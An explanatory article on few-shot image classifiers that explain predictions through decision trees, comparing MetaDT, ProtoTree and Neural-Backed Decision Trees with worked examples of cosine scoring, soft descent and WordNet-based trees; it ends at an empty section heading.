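# Few-shot image classifiers that explain each prediction with a decision path

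## Few-shot image classification and decision paths

A few-shot image classifier learns to recognise new classes of image from very few labelled examples, usually one to five per class. Such classifiers are useful where images are scarce, as with rare or newly discovered objects. Most return only the name of a class. A few reach the name through a decision tree, so they can also give a decision path, which is the list of choices that led to the name, such as animal, then canine, then malamute.

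Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *MetaDT*, presented what they believed to be the first decision tree for few-shot learning. They had in mind uses such as medical diagnosis, where a prediction needs an explanation. Attempts to combine decision trees with neural networks are much older, and Wan, Dunlap and colleagues (2020), in *NBDT*, trace them back three decades. They report that modern methods based on those early designs perform poorly on standard image classification.

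### A task with five new classes

A neural network, a program that gets its numerical settings from training on examples, normally needs hundreds or thousands of images to learn a class. Few-shot learning reduces this need by first training the network on base classes, which have many labelled images. The network then has to recognise novel classes, which are not among the base classes, from a handful of images each.

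Researchers evaluate few-shot classifiers on N-way K-shot tasks, which have N novel classes and K labelled images of each. In a 5-way 1-shot task, the classes might be malamute, African hunting dog, lion, school bus and vase. The classifier receives a support set of five labelled photographs, one per class. It then receives an unlabelled query image, say of another malamute, and must assign it to one of the five classes. Random guessing is right one time in N, or 20% of the time here. A 5-way 5-shot task differs only in its support set, which has 25 photographs. One odd support photograph can spoil the result of a single task, so researchers average over many tasks. Zhang and colleagues used 600.

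Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, argued that training should resemble the test. They drew small practice tasks from the base classes, each with its own support set and query images, and adjusted the network to reduce its errors on the queries. This is a form of meta-learning, which means training on many small tasks so that a new task needs few examples. Meta-learning may not be necessary, since Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Baseline*, found that ordinary training on all the base classes at once outperformed many meta-learning methods. Adding practice tasks afterwards often helped a little.

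### WordNet and the test sets

WordNet is a database of English words that links each noun to broader nouns, called hypernyms, by the relation "is a kind of". The links from "malamute" lead up through "sled dog", "dog" and "canine" to "animal", and every chain ends at the root, "entity", as *Ontology-based n-ball Concept Embeddings Informing Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) describes. A class that contains several others, such as "canine", is a superclass. WordNet is not quite a tree, since some nouns have more than one parent, so *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) slightly alters the graph for methods that require a tree.

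ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, takes its class names from WordNet, so any dataset drawn from ImageNet comes with a class hierarchy. Vinyals and colleagues built miniImageNet from 100 of its classes, with 600 images per class at 84 by 84 pixels. Researchers now usually use 64 of these classes for training, 16 for tuning and 20 for testing. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* (2018) introduced CIFAR-FS, a similar dataset drawn from the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of CIFAR-100.

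Both sets divide their classes at random, so a novel dog breed may have close relatives among the base classes that make it easier to recognize. To avoid this, Ren, Triantafillou and colleagues (2018) introduced tieredImageNet in *Meta-Learning for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Classification*. It groups 608 ImageNet classes into 34 broad categories and assigns 20 whole categories to training, 6 to tuning and 8 to testing. This ought to hurt a classifier that uses a tree more than one that doesn't, because the superclasses on the way to a novel class may be new as well.

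In 2016, comparing raw pixels gave 23.0% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet, barely above chance. The best version of Matching Networks reached 46.6%.

### The cosine classifier

The standard few-shot classifier without a tree works on feature vectors. A feature extractor, usually a trained network without its last layer, turns each image into a list of numbers, and training makes these lists similar for images of the same class. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but the example here uses three.

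Each class gets a prototype, the mean of its support images' feature vectors; with one image per class, the prototype is simply that image's vector. The classifier then computes the cosine of the angle between the query's vector q and each prototype w:

cos(q, w) = (q · w) / (|q| |w|)

Suppose the query's vector is (3, 4, 0) and the malamute prototype is (4, 3, 0). Their dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 + 0×0 = 24. Both vectors have length 5, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96.

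| Class | Prototype | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| Malamute | (4, 3, 0) | 0.96 |
| Lion | (0, 4, 3) | 0.64 |
| African hunting dog | (5, 0, 0) | 0.60 |
| Vase | (3, 0, 4) | 0.36 |
| School bus | (0, 0, 5) | 0.00 |

The highest cosine wins, and the answer is malamute. Only direction counts: a prototype of (8, 6, 0) would score 0.96 too.

The classifier turns the cosines into probabilities with softmax, which raises e to the power of each cosine and divides each result by the sum of the results. Because cosines lie between −1 and 1, the probabilities are rather close together, and malamute gets only about 30%. During training, Chen and colleagues therefore multiply the cosines by a scale factor that starts at 10. A factor of 10 raises malamute's probability to 93% without changing the ranking. The scale factor also affects apparent confidence in trees, because MetaDT's nodes turn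 cosines into probabilities in the same way, with a fixed factor of 10.

The name "cosine classifier" is used for two different methods. *Local Propagation for Few-Shot Learning* (2021) reserves it for a final layer trained on the base classes, which two groups independently introduced to few-shot learning, and treats averaging the support features as a separate method. Zhang and colleagues use the name for the method of Chen and colleagues, which averages the support features and compares images to those averages by cosine similarity. In 2020 this second method reached 58.9% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet and 77.8% with five shots. It did better on tieredImageNet, supposedly the harder set, at 68.1% and 83.7%, probably because tieredImageNet has 351 training classes while miniImageNet has 64.

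Zhang and colleagues call the cosine classifier a black box. It returns five similarities and no intermediate reason. If it had answered "lion", a user could not tell from the five numbers whether the animal's coat, its pose or the grass behind it caused the mistake.

The label needs some care, though, because anyone can check the cosine step by hand, as above. Nobody can read the feature vector. Frosst and Hinton (2017) explain in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* that a single unit inside a network has no clear meaning on its own, because its effect depends on all the other units in its layer. MetaDT keeps the feature extractor and replaces only the last step, so its tree shows the route from features to class but leaves the features as opaque as before.

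### Trees, and two ways down them

A decision tree consists of nodes joined by branches, starting from a single node called the root. Each inner node tests the input and has a branch for every outcome, and each leaf, where the branches end, holds an answer. According to Frosst and Hinton, decision trees are appealing because a classification depends on a fairly short sequence of decisions that a person can go through one at a time.

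For the five classes above, the root might separate animals from man-made things. The man-made node separates school bus from vase. The animal node separates lion from canine, and the canine node separates malamute from African hunting dog.

A harder query shows a malamute half hidden behind a parked van. The root gives 0.55 to man-made and 0.45 to animal. Under man-made, school bus gets 0.6 and vase 0.4. Under animal, canine gets 0.9, and under canine, malamute gets 0.9.

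Greedy descent takes the best branch at each node and never returns. It goes to man-made, then to school bus, and the two confident nodes on the animal side never come into play. Soft descent gives every branch its probability and multiplies along each path:

- malamute: 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.36
- school bus: 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33
- vase: 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22
- lion: 0.45 × 0.1 ≈ 0.05
- African hunting dog: 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.1 ≈ 0.04

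Malamute still scores highest, although the root slightly favored the wrong branch. Soft descent corrects this error only because the root's split was nearly even. If the root had given man-made 0.7, school bus would have scored 0.42 and malamute 0.24, and soft descent would have failed as well.

Wan and colleagues, whose tree replaces a network's last layer, compared greedy and soft descent on the same trees, with many training images per class. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, their larger network scored 64.4% with greedy descent and 67.7% with soft descent. On CIFAR-10, which has ten easy classes, the two tied at 97.55%. Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, report that they could switch a trained tree from soft to greedy descent with no loss of accuracy. This would be expected if nearly every node gives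 one branch almost all of the probability, since both procedures then reach the same leaf.

Soft descent makes predictions harder to explain. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) notes that a greedy prediction involves only the nodes on one path, whereas a soft one involves the whole tree. A full binary tree with eight levels of choices has 255 inner nodes, and only eight of them lie on any given path. The problem was worse for Frosst and Hinton, because each of their leaves holds probabilities for all the classes. Averaging over the leaves gave marginally better accuracy but made every node part of the explanation, so they settled for the answer of the single most probable leaf. Even then, the path to "malamute" explains only malamute's 0.36, and one has to look at a branch outside the path to see why school bus lost.

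The amount of computation is a lesser concern. Scoring every leaf of a full binary tree takes about twice the work for each added level. *A 65 nm Trustworthy Hypoglycemia Forecasting Engine Achieving 11.3 nJ per Inference* (2026) presents a design for a tiny medical chip that avoids this by sampling paths at random, but a tree for five classes is too small for sampling to save any work.

### What a node can test

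Everything so far treats the test inside a node as given. Systems differ a good deal in what they put there.

MetaDT's nodes test for superclasses such as "canine", each represented by a vector that works the same way as a class prototype. When an image is misclassified, the path can show where the error occurred. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a Labrador retriever is misclassified as a Dalmatian, and the error occurs at the choice between spotted and solid-coloured dogs. The drawback of superclasses from WordNet is that they group classes by meaning rather than appearance. Wan and colleagues point out that WordNet places a bird closer to a cat than to a plane, although a picture of a bird in the sky looks more like a picture of a plane.

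A node can test instead for the presence of an image part. In ProtoTree, the system of Nauta and colleagues, each node holds a learned part, which can be shown as a patch from a training photograph, and the branch depends on how closely any patch of the new image matches it. A red chest, a black wing and no black stripe near the eye lead to "Scarlet Tanager". Absence counts as evidence here, which a list of similarities has no good way to express. (Nauta and colleagues call these parts prototypes, so the word means something quite different in ProtoTree.)

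Named attributes, such as "striped" or "aquatic", can apply to objects from different families. Fish and boats are both aquatic, and pencils and wires are both cylindrical. Wan and colleagues found many such groupings in trees they built from a network's own weights, including a node that seemed to separate underwater scenes from scenes on land. WordNet has few names for such groupings. The researchers had to guess each node's meaning and then check the guess against images of classes absent from training, so a node's name can be wrong.

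Lastly, a node can hold a question in words. *MYOPIA* (Mesabah, Elmansoury and Großmann, 2026) uses trees of questions written by a language model and then refined by people. Vision-language models, which are trained on both images and text, answer the questions. Anyone can read the resulting path. However, the descent is greedy, so one wrong answer permanently excludes the right class.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

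A readable decision path may still misrepresent the computation behind the answer. The standard terms for this problem come from natural language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separated two properties that researchers often conflated. An explanation is plausible to the degree that people find it convincing, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Their worst case is an explanation that is plausible but not faithful, such as one that persuades a judge who is weighing a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend.

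People therefore cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it or by checking whether it helps them work better. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words, such as nouns and verbs, when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon catch more errors, even though the highlighting would have nothing to do with how the model decided.

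Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs proof, and want models described this way to pass the same tests as explanations added after the fact. This applies directly to decision trees. Attention weights, numbers inside a language model that seem to mark which words mattered, were once considered inherently interpretable, but later studies cast doubt on this. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, and ask instead how faithful it is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

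One of the tests they describe shows why trees are hard to evaluate. An explanation method fails this test if it gives different explanations for similar images with the same answer. A tree with one leaf per class cannot fail, because every image that ends at the "malamute" leaf has the same path, whether the animal is in plain view or half hidden behind a van. Only the probabilities at the nodes differ between images, and a list of choices omits them.

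## Decision trees grown from many images: ProtoTree and Neural-Backed Decision Trees

ProtoTree and Neural-Backed Decision Trees (NBDTs) both classify an image by following a decision path, and they come fairly close to ordinary networks in accuracy. Neither is a few-shot classifier. ProtoTree learned from about 30 photographs of each bird species, and NBDTs learned from hundreds or thousands of images per class. A support set of one to five images per class is too small for what each tree has to learn.

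### How ProtoTree classifies a bird

Nauta and colleagues tested ProtoTree on 196 types of car and on CUB-200-2011, which contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Wah, Branson and colleagues note in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* that even expert bird watchers can hardly tell some of the species apart. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 5,994 of the photographs for training, or about 30 per species.

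A neural network first turns the photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, with 256 numbers for each patch. The prototype in each inner node, the learned image part, is also a list of 256 numbers. The node measures the distance from its prototype to each of the 49 patches and keeps the smallest distance, d. The image then goes right with probability

p(right) = e^(−d)

and left with probability 1 − p(right). An exact match has d = 0 and sends the image right with certainty. A distance of 0.1 gives 0.90 and a distance of 2 gives 0.14. Only the best match counts, so a red chest can be anywhere in the picture.

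Each leaf holds a probability for each of the 200 species. With soft descent, a species' predicted probability is the sum of its probabilities at all the leaves, each weighted by the probability that the image reaches that leaf. If an image reaches a leaf with probability 0.8, and the leaf gives Scarlet Tanager a probability of 0.95, that leaf adds 0.76 to Scarlet Tanager's total.

ProtoTree builds on ProtoPNet, an earlier system without a tree. ProtoPNet learns ten parts for each class and adds up weighted similarity scores. For 200 species, every prediction uses all 2,000 parts.

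### Training and pruning

Nauta and colleagues choose a height h before training a ProtoTree and start with a full binary tree of that height, which has 2^h leaves and 2^h − 1 prototypes. The prototypes start as random numbers, and each leaf starts with equal probabilities for all species. The prototypes and the network are then trained together by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a network in small steps to reduce its errors.

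Training updates the leaves with a separate rule because gradient descent gave worse results for them. For each training image, the leaves split credit for the correct species in proportion to how much each contributed to the probability that the whole tree gave that species. A leaf that already does well on Scarlet Tanagers therefore comes to assign that species a higher probability.

By the end of training, most leaves either predict a single species or still give every species a probability of about 1/200, or 0.005. Pruning removes the leaves whose highest probability is 0.01 or less, along with any branches left without leaves. This reduces a height-9 tree for birds from 511 prototypes to about 202, roughly one per species, and barely changes accuracy, from 82.21% to 82.19%.

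At this point a prototype is a list of numbers. To make it visible, ProtoTree replaces it with the nearest patch from a training photograph. The average distance between the two is 0.002, so the swap has practically no effect on accuracy. In the finished tree, a path has 3 to 9 choices, with an average of 8.3. Greedy descent gives the same species as soft descent for 98.7% of test images.

The tree's height has to suit the number of classes. With height 7, the tree has 128 leaves for 200 species. Most useful leaves predict one species, so at least 72 species have no leaf of their own, and Nauta and colleagues report an accuracy of only 41.8%. Height 8 gives 81.0%, and going from height 9 to height 11 adds only 0.2 points.

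| System | Birds | Cars | Parts in the bird model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 79.2% | 86.1% | 2,000 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2% | 86.6% | 202 |
| Five ProtoTrees, averaged | 87.2% | 91.5% | 1,008 |
| Best uninterpretable network compared | 87.5% | 93.8% | none |

Part of ProtoTree's lead over ProtoPNet on birds probably comes from its larger network, which had already been trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of plant and animal photographs. On cars, where ProtoTree's network had no such specialised pretraining, the lead is only half a percentage point. Averaging five trees nearly matches the uninterpretable network's accuracy on birds, but each explanation then consists of five paths with up to 45 parts in total.

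These figures date from 2021, and accuracy on the bird photographs has not changed very much since. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests a system that scores named concepts before it picks a class. The best ordinary network in that paper reached 86.7% on CUB, and the concept model built on the same network reached 84.6%. With three other networks, using concepts lowered accuracy by between 1.5 and 5.9 points. *ProtoSolo* (Peng, He and Chen, 2025) explains each prediction with a single learned part and drops the tree. *An interpretable framework using foundation models for fish sex identification* (2026) still uses a tree, three levels deep, to tell female from male delta smelt.

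The visible parts can reveal when a tree relies on the background instead of the bird. One node separates the Gray Catbird from the Black Tern by the presence of a green leaf, because the terns in the training photographs are usually surrounded by sky or water. Nodes near the root are often harder to interpret than nodes near the leaves. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022) found that many parts marked "present" on a path had little to do with the class.

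### Neural-Backed Decision Trees

An NBDT starts from a trained network whose last layer holds a vector of weights for each class. To score a class, the network multiplies each weight by the matching number in the image's feature vector and adds up the results. Wan and colleagues scale the weight vectors to equal length, then repeatedly merge the most similar classes or groups until only one group remains. These mergers form the tree, so nobody has to supply superclasses.

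Each inner node gets the average of the weights of all the classes below it, so its score for an image is the average of those classes' scores, which the network has already computed. Softmax turns the scores of a node's children into branch probabilities, and soft descent multiplies these along each path to get the probability of each class.

The researchers name the inner nodes after the tree is built. Each node gets the name of the closest WordNet ancestor shared by all the classes below it, so a node above dog and cat becomes "mammal". This only works if the groups are sensible. The tree built from a network with 97.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 separates animals from vehicles, but the tree from a network with 93.6% accuracy groups airplane, cat and frog together.

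With averaging, a class can lose because another class in its group scores low. Suppose a network scores an image 5.0 for cat, 1.0 for dog, 4.0 for car and 3.8 for truck. A flat classifier predicts cat. In the tree, the animal node scores (5.0 + 1.0)/2 = 3.0 and the vehicle node scores (4.0 + 3.8)/2 = 3.9, so the root gives vehicle a probability of 0.71 and animal 0.29. Car then gets 0.71 × 0.55 ≈ 0.39 and cat gets 0.29 × 0.98 ≈ 0.28, so the tree predicts car.

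Ordinary training doesn't prevent this, since it only rewards the network for scoring the right class above the others. On TinyImageNet, a tree built on an ordinarily trained network reached 45.5% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for the network alone. Wan and colleagues therefore add a tree supervision loss, a second penalty that grows when soft descent gives the right class a low probability. They increase its weight gradually because it slows learning early on, when the class weights aren't yet meaningful. With this loss, the tree reached 64.2% (a table in their appendix has 63.8%).

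The loss also improves the network when one ignores the tree and uses it as a flat classifier again:

| Dataset and network | Flat, ordinary training | Flat, with tree loss | Tree, with tree loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 75.9% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 82.1% | 82.9% | 83.0% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 64.1% | 66.6% | 64.2% |
| TinyImageNet, WideResNet | 67.7% | 68.5% | 67.7% |

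Wan and colleagues compare the tree with the ordinarily trained network and conclude that the tree is at least as accurate. A fairer comparison is with a flat classifier given the same extra training. The tree matches that classifier on CIFAR-100 and scores 0.8 to 2.3 points lower on TinyImageNet. So the gain seems to come from the extra training, and following the path lowers accuracy slightly or not at all.

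In 2020, the tree reached 76.6% accuracy on full ImageNet and its network reached 77.2%. The later fine-tuned networks in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reach 84.5% to 87.1%.

One experiment comes close to the few-shot problem. Wan and colleagues took a tree trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and gave it images from 71 classes it had never trained on, to test whether the root would send them to the correct side of "animal or vehicle". The root chose correctly for 74.8% of the images, while the flat network picked a class on the correct side for 66.1%. Inner nodes do carry over to new classes, though a quarter of the images went wrong at the easiest choice in the tree. Even when an image goes the right way, the tree can't identify its class, because a novel class has no leaf. For example, the tree sent 90% of teddy bears to "animal" and classified 30% of them as dogs.

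### Why a few images cannot grow a tree

Growing a new tree from the support set, the obvious way to get leaves for new classes, would be difficult with only five photographs, judging by ProtoTree. Its bird model with height 8 has 24 million adjustable numbers. Nauta and colleagues fitted them to nearly 30,000 images, including four extra crops that they cut from each training photograph using hand-drawn boxes around the birds.

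Almost all of those numbers belong to the network, so one could freeze the network and learn only the tree. The number of parameters is then modest, but a worse problem remains. In a 5-way 1-shot task, take any patch from the malamute's photograph and use it as a prototype. It matches its own photograph perfectly and the other four less well. That is true of the malamute's face, and just as true of the grass behind it. All 49 patches single out the malamute, and nothing in the support set tells a good one from a bad one. With 30 photographs per class most patches of grass would fail, because other malamutes would be standing on snow or carpet. Even so, the green leaf got through. (Learned parts can work with few images if the tree goes, as in *Interpretable Few-Shot Image Classification via Prototypical Concept-Guided Mixture of LoRA Experts* (2025).)

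Classical decision trees have the same trouble with attributes. The standard recipe tries every available attribute at a node and keeps the one with the highest information gain, meaning the one that most reduces uncertainty about the class. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the share of each class at the node. Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit. An attribute that separates them perfectly brings it to 0, and so has a gain of 1 bit, the most possible. The procedure then repeats on each side of the split.

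Trees of this kind perform poorly on image features even when labels are plentiful. Wan and colleagues grew one from a network's features and scored 64.5% on CIFAR-100, 11 points below the network. They blame overfitting, which means learning accidental details of the training images as if they were general rules. Their comparison does not fully isolate the cause, because their own clustered tree scored even lower, at 61.9%, before they added the tree loss.

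With a handful of images, arithmetic settles the matter. None of these papers makes the following calculation, but it is short. Take two classes with K images each, and m yes/no attributes that have nothing to do with the classes, so that each image gets a yes or a no by a fair coin toss. An attribute separates the classes perfectly if all K images of the first class get yes and all K of the second get no, or the other way round. Each pattern fixes 2K tosses and has probability 2^(−2K). There are two such patterns, so the chance for one attribute is

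2 × 2^(−2K) = 2^(1−2K)

and the expected number of false perfect splits is m × 2^(1−2K). For m, a realistic figure is the 312 yes/no attributes that Wah and colleagues provide for the bird photographs.

| Images per class (K) | Chance per attribute | Expected false splits among 312 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 156 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 39 |
| 3 | 1/32 | about 10 |
| 5 | 1/512 | about 0.6 |
| 30 | 2^(−59) | practically 0 |

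In a two-class task with one image per class, half of the useless attributes separate the training images perfectly. A useful attribute that also separates them has the same information gain as the other 156, so the choice among them is random. The same problem occurs at the lower nodes of a tree for a larger task. Once the other classes have been split off, only two photographs are left for choosing the attribute that separates malamute from African hunting dog.

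Five images per class look much safer, but an expected 0.6 false perfect splits is still high. If the attributes are independent, the chance of at least one is 46%. Even good attributes rarely split real photographs perfectly, because a bird may hide its belly or an annotator may make a mistake. If one mistake is allowed among the ten images, the chance that a useless attribute passes rises to 22/1024, and about seven of the 312 pass.

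Real attributes are neither independent nor equally likely to be present or absent. The 312 attributes fall into 28 groups, one of which consists of 15 belly colours, so a bird with a grey belly will mostly get a no for the other 14. Correlation alone doesn't change the expected number of false splits, but it makes them occur in clusters. Uneven odds matter more. If each attribute held for only one image in 15, the expected number would fall to about 39 at K = 1 and to almost zero at K = 5. The one-shot result therefore still holds, but the five-shot result depends on the attributes.

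A tree is more likely to find a perfect split by chance on network features than on attributes, because the features are numbers and the tree may put its threshold anywhere. Two images almost always differ on every feature, so with one image per class every feature gives a perfect split. With five per class, a random feature puts all of one class above all of the other with probability 2/252. ResNet50, the network inside ProtoTree, produces 2,048 features, and if they were all irrelevant and independent, about 16 would still separate the two classes perfectly. A cosine classifier uses the same features but combines all of them, so the chance differences partly cancel out.

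False splits harm a tree's explanations as well as its accuracy. Jensen (1997), in *Adjusting for Multiple Testing in Decision Tree Pruning*, points out that the parts of a tree that fit random variation are wrong and can mislead its users. Pruning is the common remedy, but ProtoTree's version would not help here, because it removes leaves that do not clearly predict one class, and a false perfect split produces leaves that look completely certain.

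### Structure from outside the support set

The questions therefore have to be chosen using something other than the support set. Zhang and colleagues describe learning the tree's structure and its nodes from few examples as the key challenge for MetaDT. They take the structure from the WordNet taxonomy and keep it fixed. They train a second network on the base classes, which have plenty of images, to produce the vectors for the nodes, and use the support images only to adjust those vectors.

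When Wan and colleagues replaced their clustered tree with one from the WordNet taxonomy, accuracy fell from 77.1% to 74.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 64.2% to 60.3% on TinyImageNet. The base classes could in principle also supply the tree's structure. A feature extractor trained on them places similar images close together, so one could cluster the prototypes of five novel classes much as Wan and colleagues cluster class weights. With one photograph per class, however, an unusual pose might move a class to the wrong branch.

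A language model can also write the tree. In *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models*, Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk (2025) follow the classical method but get the probabilities from the model instead of counting them from training data. Their trees were competitive with some trees grown from labelled examples. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) reports more mixed results, with trees written by language models doing clearly better than trees fitted to the data on 27% of the datasets. Both papers work with tables, where each column already has a name, such as "age", and recorded values. A photograph has no such values, so the image trees of Mesabah and colleagues use a vision-language model to decide, for example, whether a bird's belly is grey.

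## MetaDT: how it builds a tree for classes it has never seen

MetaDT builds a complete tree before it uses any support image. It takes the branches from WordNet and uses the names of the classes and superclasses to give every node an initial vector.

Zhang and colleagues posted the first version of MetaDT in March 2022, and a second appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Circuits and Systems for Video Technology* in June 2023. Both build the tree from a class hierarchy and compute its vectors with the same kind of network. The journal version adds visual attention at each node, which gives a heatmap for each decision. The formulas, layer sizes and training settings given here come from the 2022 version.

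### From class names to a tree

For each task, MetaDT takes the class names and follows WordNet's hypernym links upwards to find their superclasses. The classes become the leaves, and paths join where classes share a superclass. Pomeranian and bichon frise, for example, meet at "dog". A simplified tree for malamute, African hunting dog, lion, school bus and vase has nine nodes:

- entity
  - animal
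    - lion
    - canine
      - malamute
      - African hunting dog
  - man-made thing
    - school bus
    - vase

Nobody has to label photographs as canines or animals. The label "malamute" already implies every superclass on the way to the root.

The full WordNet chain from "malamute" to "entity" is much longer, and most of its superclasses would have only one child in a task this small. A node with one child offers no choice, so it would only add a name to the decision path. Zhang and colleagues presumably leave out most of these nodes, since their example trees have only four layers. Without them, a tree for five classes has at most four branching nodes.

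How much the tree can explain depends on which classes are in the task. *Exploring intra-task relations to improve meta-learning algorithms* (2023) criticises miniImageNet because its randomly selected classes are very distinct. Five such classes may share few superclasses below "animal" or "man-made thing", in which case the path is short and not very informative. If a task includes two dog breeds, the tree needs a finer distinction to separate them.

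WordNet is not quite a tree. The graph that the same paper built for the ImageNet classes has 32,324 nodes and 32,544 links, 221 more than a tree of that size. MetaDT's formula for class probabilities assumes a single path to each leaf, so where WordNet has two, one must be removed, and the choice affects the explanation.

A fixed hierarchy avoids the false splits that a handful of images would produce, but the images do not affect which questions the tree contains. *Learning a Decision Tree Algorithm with Transformers* (2024) takes the opposite approach with MetaTree, a model that generates the split at each node and can build deeper trees than those it trained on. The method in *Hyperbolic Knowledge Transfer with Class Hierarchy for Few-Shot Learning* (Zhang, 2022) learns from the class hierarchy but picks the class with the nearest prototype, without following a path through the hierarchy.

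Because MetaDT relies on WordNet, it is awkward to use for recognizing newly discovered objects, which is one of the motivations for few-shot learning. A new species may have no entry in WordNet, so somebody would have to decide where it belongs in the hierarchy before MetaDT could build a tree.

### A vector for every name

At this stage the tree consists of words and links. MetaDT converts the words into vectors of 300 numbers using GloVe, a collection of word vectors published in 2014. GloVe's vectors are based on which words occur near each other in text, so words with similar uses tend to have similar vectors.

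When a class name has several words, MetaDT averages their GloVe vectors, so "African hunting dog" gets the mean of the vectors for "African", "hunting" and "dog". This is crude. For example, the vector for "school bus" ends up halfway between those for "school" and "bus", although a school bus looks nothing like a school. GloVe also gives each word one vector for all its meanings, so the vector for "canine" reflects teeth as well as dogs.

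Word vectors can't be compared directly with image features. GloVe represents each name with 300 numbers, while MetaDT's feature extractor, a twelve-layer network called ResNet12, represents each image with 640, and the two sets of numbers have no natural correspondence. A network can learn to translate names into image features from the base classes, which have both names and plenty of images. It learns where in the space of image features a name like "golden retriever" should go. For a new name with a similar word vector, the same network should give a sensible first guess of its position.

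### What the graph convolution does

The translator is a graph convolution, a type of network that combines the numbers at each node with those of its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues call theirs the decision tree inference network. It has three layers:

θ = Â · ReLU(Â · ReLU(Â H W₀) W₁) W₂

H is a table of the word vectors, with one row for each node. Â records which nodes are linked, normalised so that nodes with many links don't produce very large numbers. W₀, W₁ and W₂ are tables of adjustable weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result, θ, is also a table with one row for each node.

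The first (innermost) layer mixes each node's word vector with those of its neighbours and uses W₀ to convert the result into 1,024 numbers. The second layer mixes these vectors among neighbours again and produces 2,048 numbers per node, and the third repeats the process to produce 640. The image features also have 640 numbers, so MetaDT can compare an image with "canine" as directly as with "malamute".

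The mixing is easiest to see with vectors of two numbers. Let malamute be (2, 0), African hunting dog (0, 2) and canine (2, 2). In a standard graph convolution, every node also has a link to itself, so malamute has two links (itself and canine) and canine has four (itself, animal and the two breeds). The usual normalisation gives each link a weight of 1 divided by the square root of the product of the two nodes' link counts. Malamute therefore keeps 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5 of its own vector and receives 1/√(2 × 4) ≈ 0.35 of canine's:

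0.5 × (2, 0) + 0.35 × (2, 2) ≈ (1.71, 0.71)

By the same calculation, African hunting dog becomes (0.71, 1.71). The cosine between the two breeds rises from 0 to 0.71. Both have moved towards "canine", which helps if one of the names is rare and has a poor word vector. But the breeds are also more alike now, and the canine node has to separate them, so training has to find weights that bring the difference out again.

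Each node needs a link to itself, although Zhang and colleagues say only that links join "associated" nodes. Malamute and African hunting dog have the same single neighbour, canine. If their new vectors were computed only from neighbours, the two would always get identical vectors, and the canine node would give each a probability of 0.5 for every image, however long the network trained.

After three layers, a node's vector depends on the names of nodes up to three links away. For malamute, these are canine, African hunting dog, animal, lion and entity. "Man-made thing" is four links away, so it does not affect malamute's vector.

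The three weight tables are the same for every tree, so one network can handle any set of classes with usable names. Together they contain 300 × 1,024 + 1,024 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 640 weights, or about 3.7 million. To limit overfitting, training uses dropout, which randomly sets half of the numbers in each layer except the last to zero.

### From vectors to a decision path

Once every node has a vector, classification is similar to what a cosine classifier does, but it takes place among a few siblings at a time. At node i, MetaDT computes the cosine between the image's features f(x) and the vector θ of each child. It multiplies the cosines by 10 and applies softmax:

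P(j | i, x) = e^(10 cos(f(x), θⱼ)) / Σ e^(10 cos(f(x), θ_c))

The left side is the probability of moving from node i to its child j, and the sum runs over all children c of node i.

Suppose a photograph of a lion has a cosine of 0.500 with "animal" and 0.415 with "man-made thing". Multiplying the difference of 0.085 by 10 gives 0.85, so "animal" gets a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−0.85)) ≈ 0.70. If the photograph's cosines with "lion" and "canine" are 0.62 and 0.58, "lion" gets about 0.60. Small differences between cosines can therefore decide a path. A difference of 0.2 would give the better branch a probability of 0.88.

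MetaDT scores the classes by soft descent. Zhang and colleagues give the example 1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. The 1 is the probability of being at the root, where every image starts. With made-up probabilities for the remaining branches, the whole tree looks like this:

| Class | Branch probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 1 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.420 |
| Malamute | 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.252 |
| School bus | 1 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.240 |
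| Vase | 1 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.060 |
| African hunting dog | 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.028 |

The scores add up to 1 for any image because each node divides all of its probability among its children. Lion has the highest score, and its decision path is entity, animal, lion. The path doesn't show how close the choice between lion and canine was.

As in an NBDT, the tree can disagree with a flat classifier that uses the same vectors. The photograph could have a cosine of 0.70 with "school bus", above its 0.62 with "lion", and the tree would still predict "lion" if the root favoured "animal" strongly enough.

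Multiplication also puts classes deep in the tree at a disadvantage. Suppose an image has the same cosine with every node, so it contains no evidence for any class. A flat classifier gives each of the five classes 0.20. The tree gives lion, school bus and vase 0.25 each, and the two dogs 0.125 each, because the dogs are one choice further down. Training can partly compensate by moving the vectors, but a class's score can never exceed the lowest branch probability on its path, and three choices at 0.9 multiply to only 0.73.

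### Mixing in a cosine classifier

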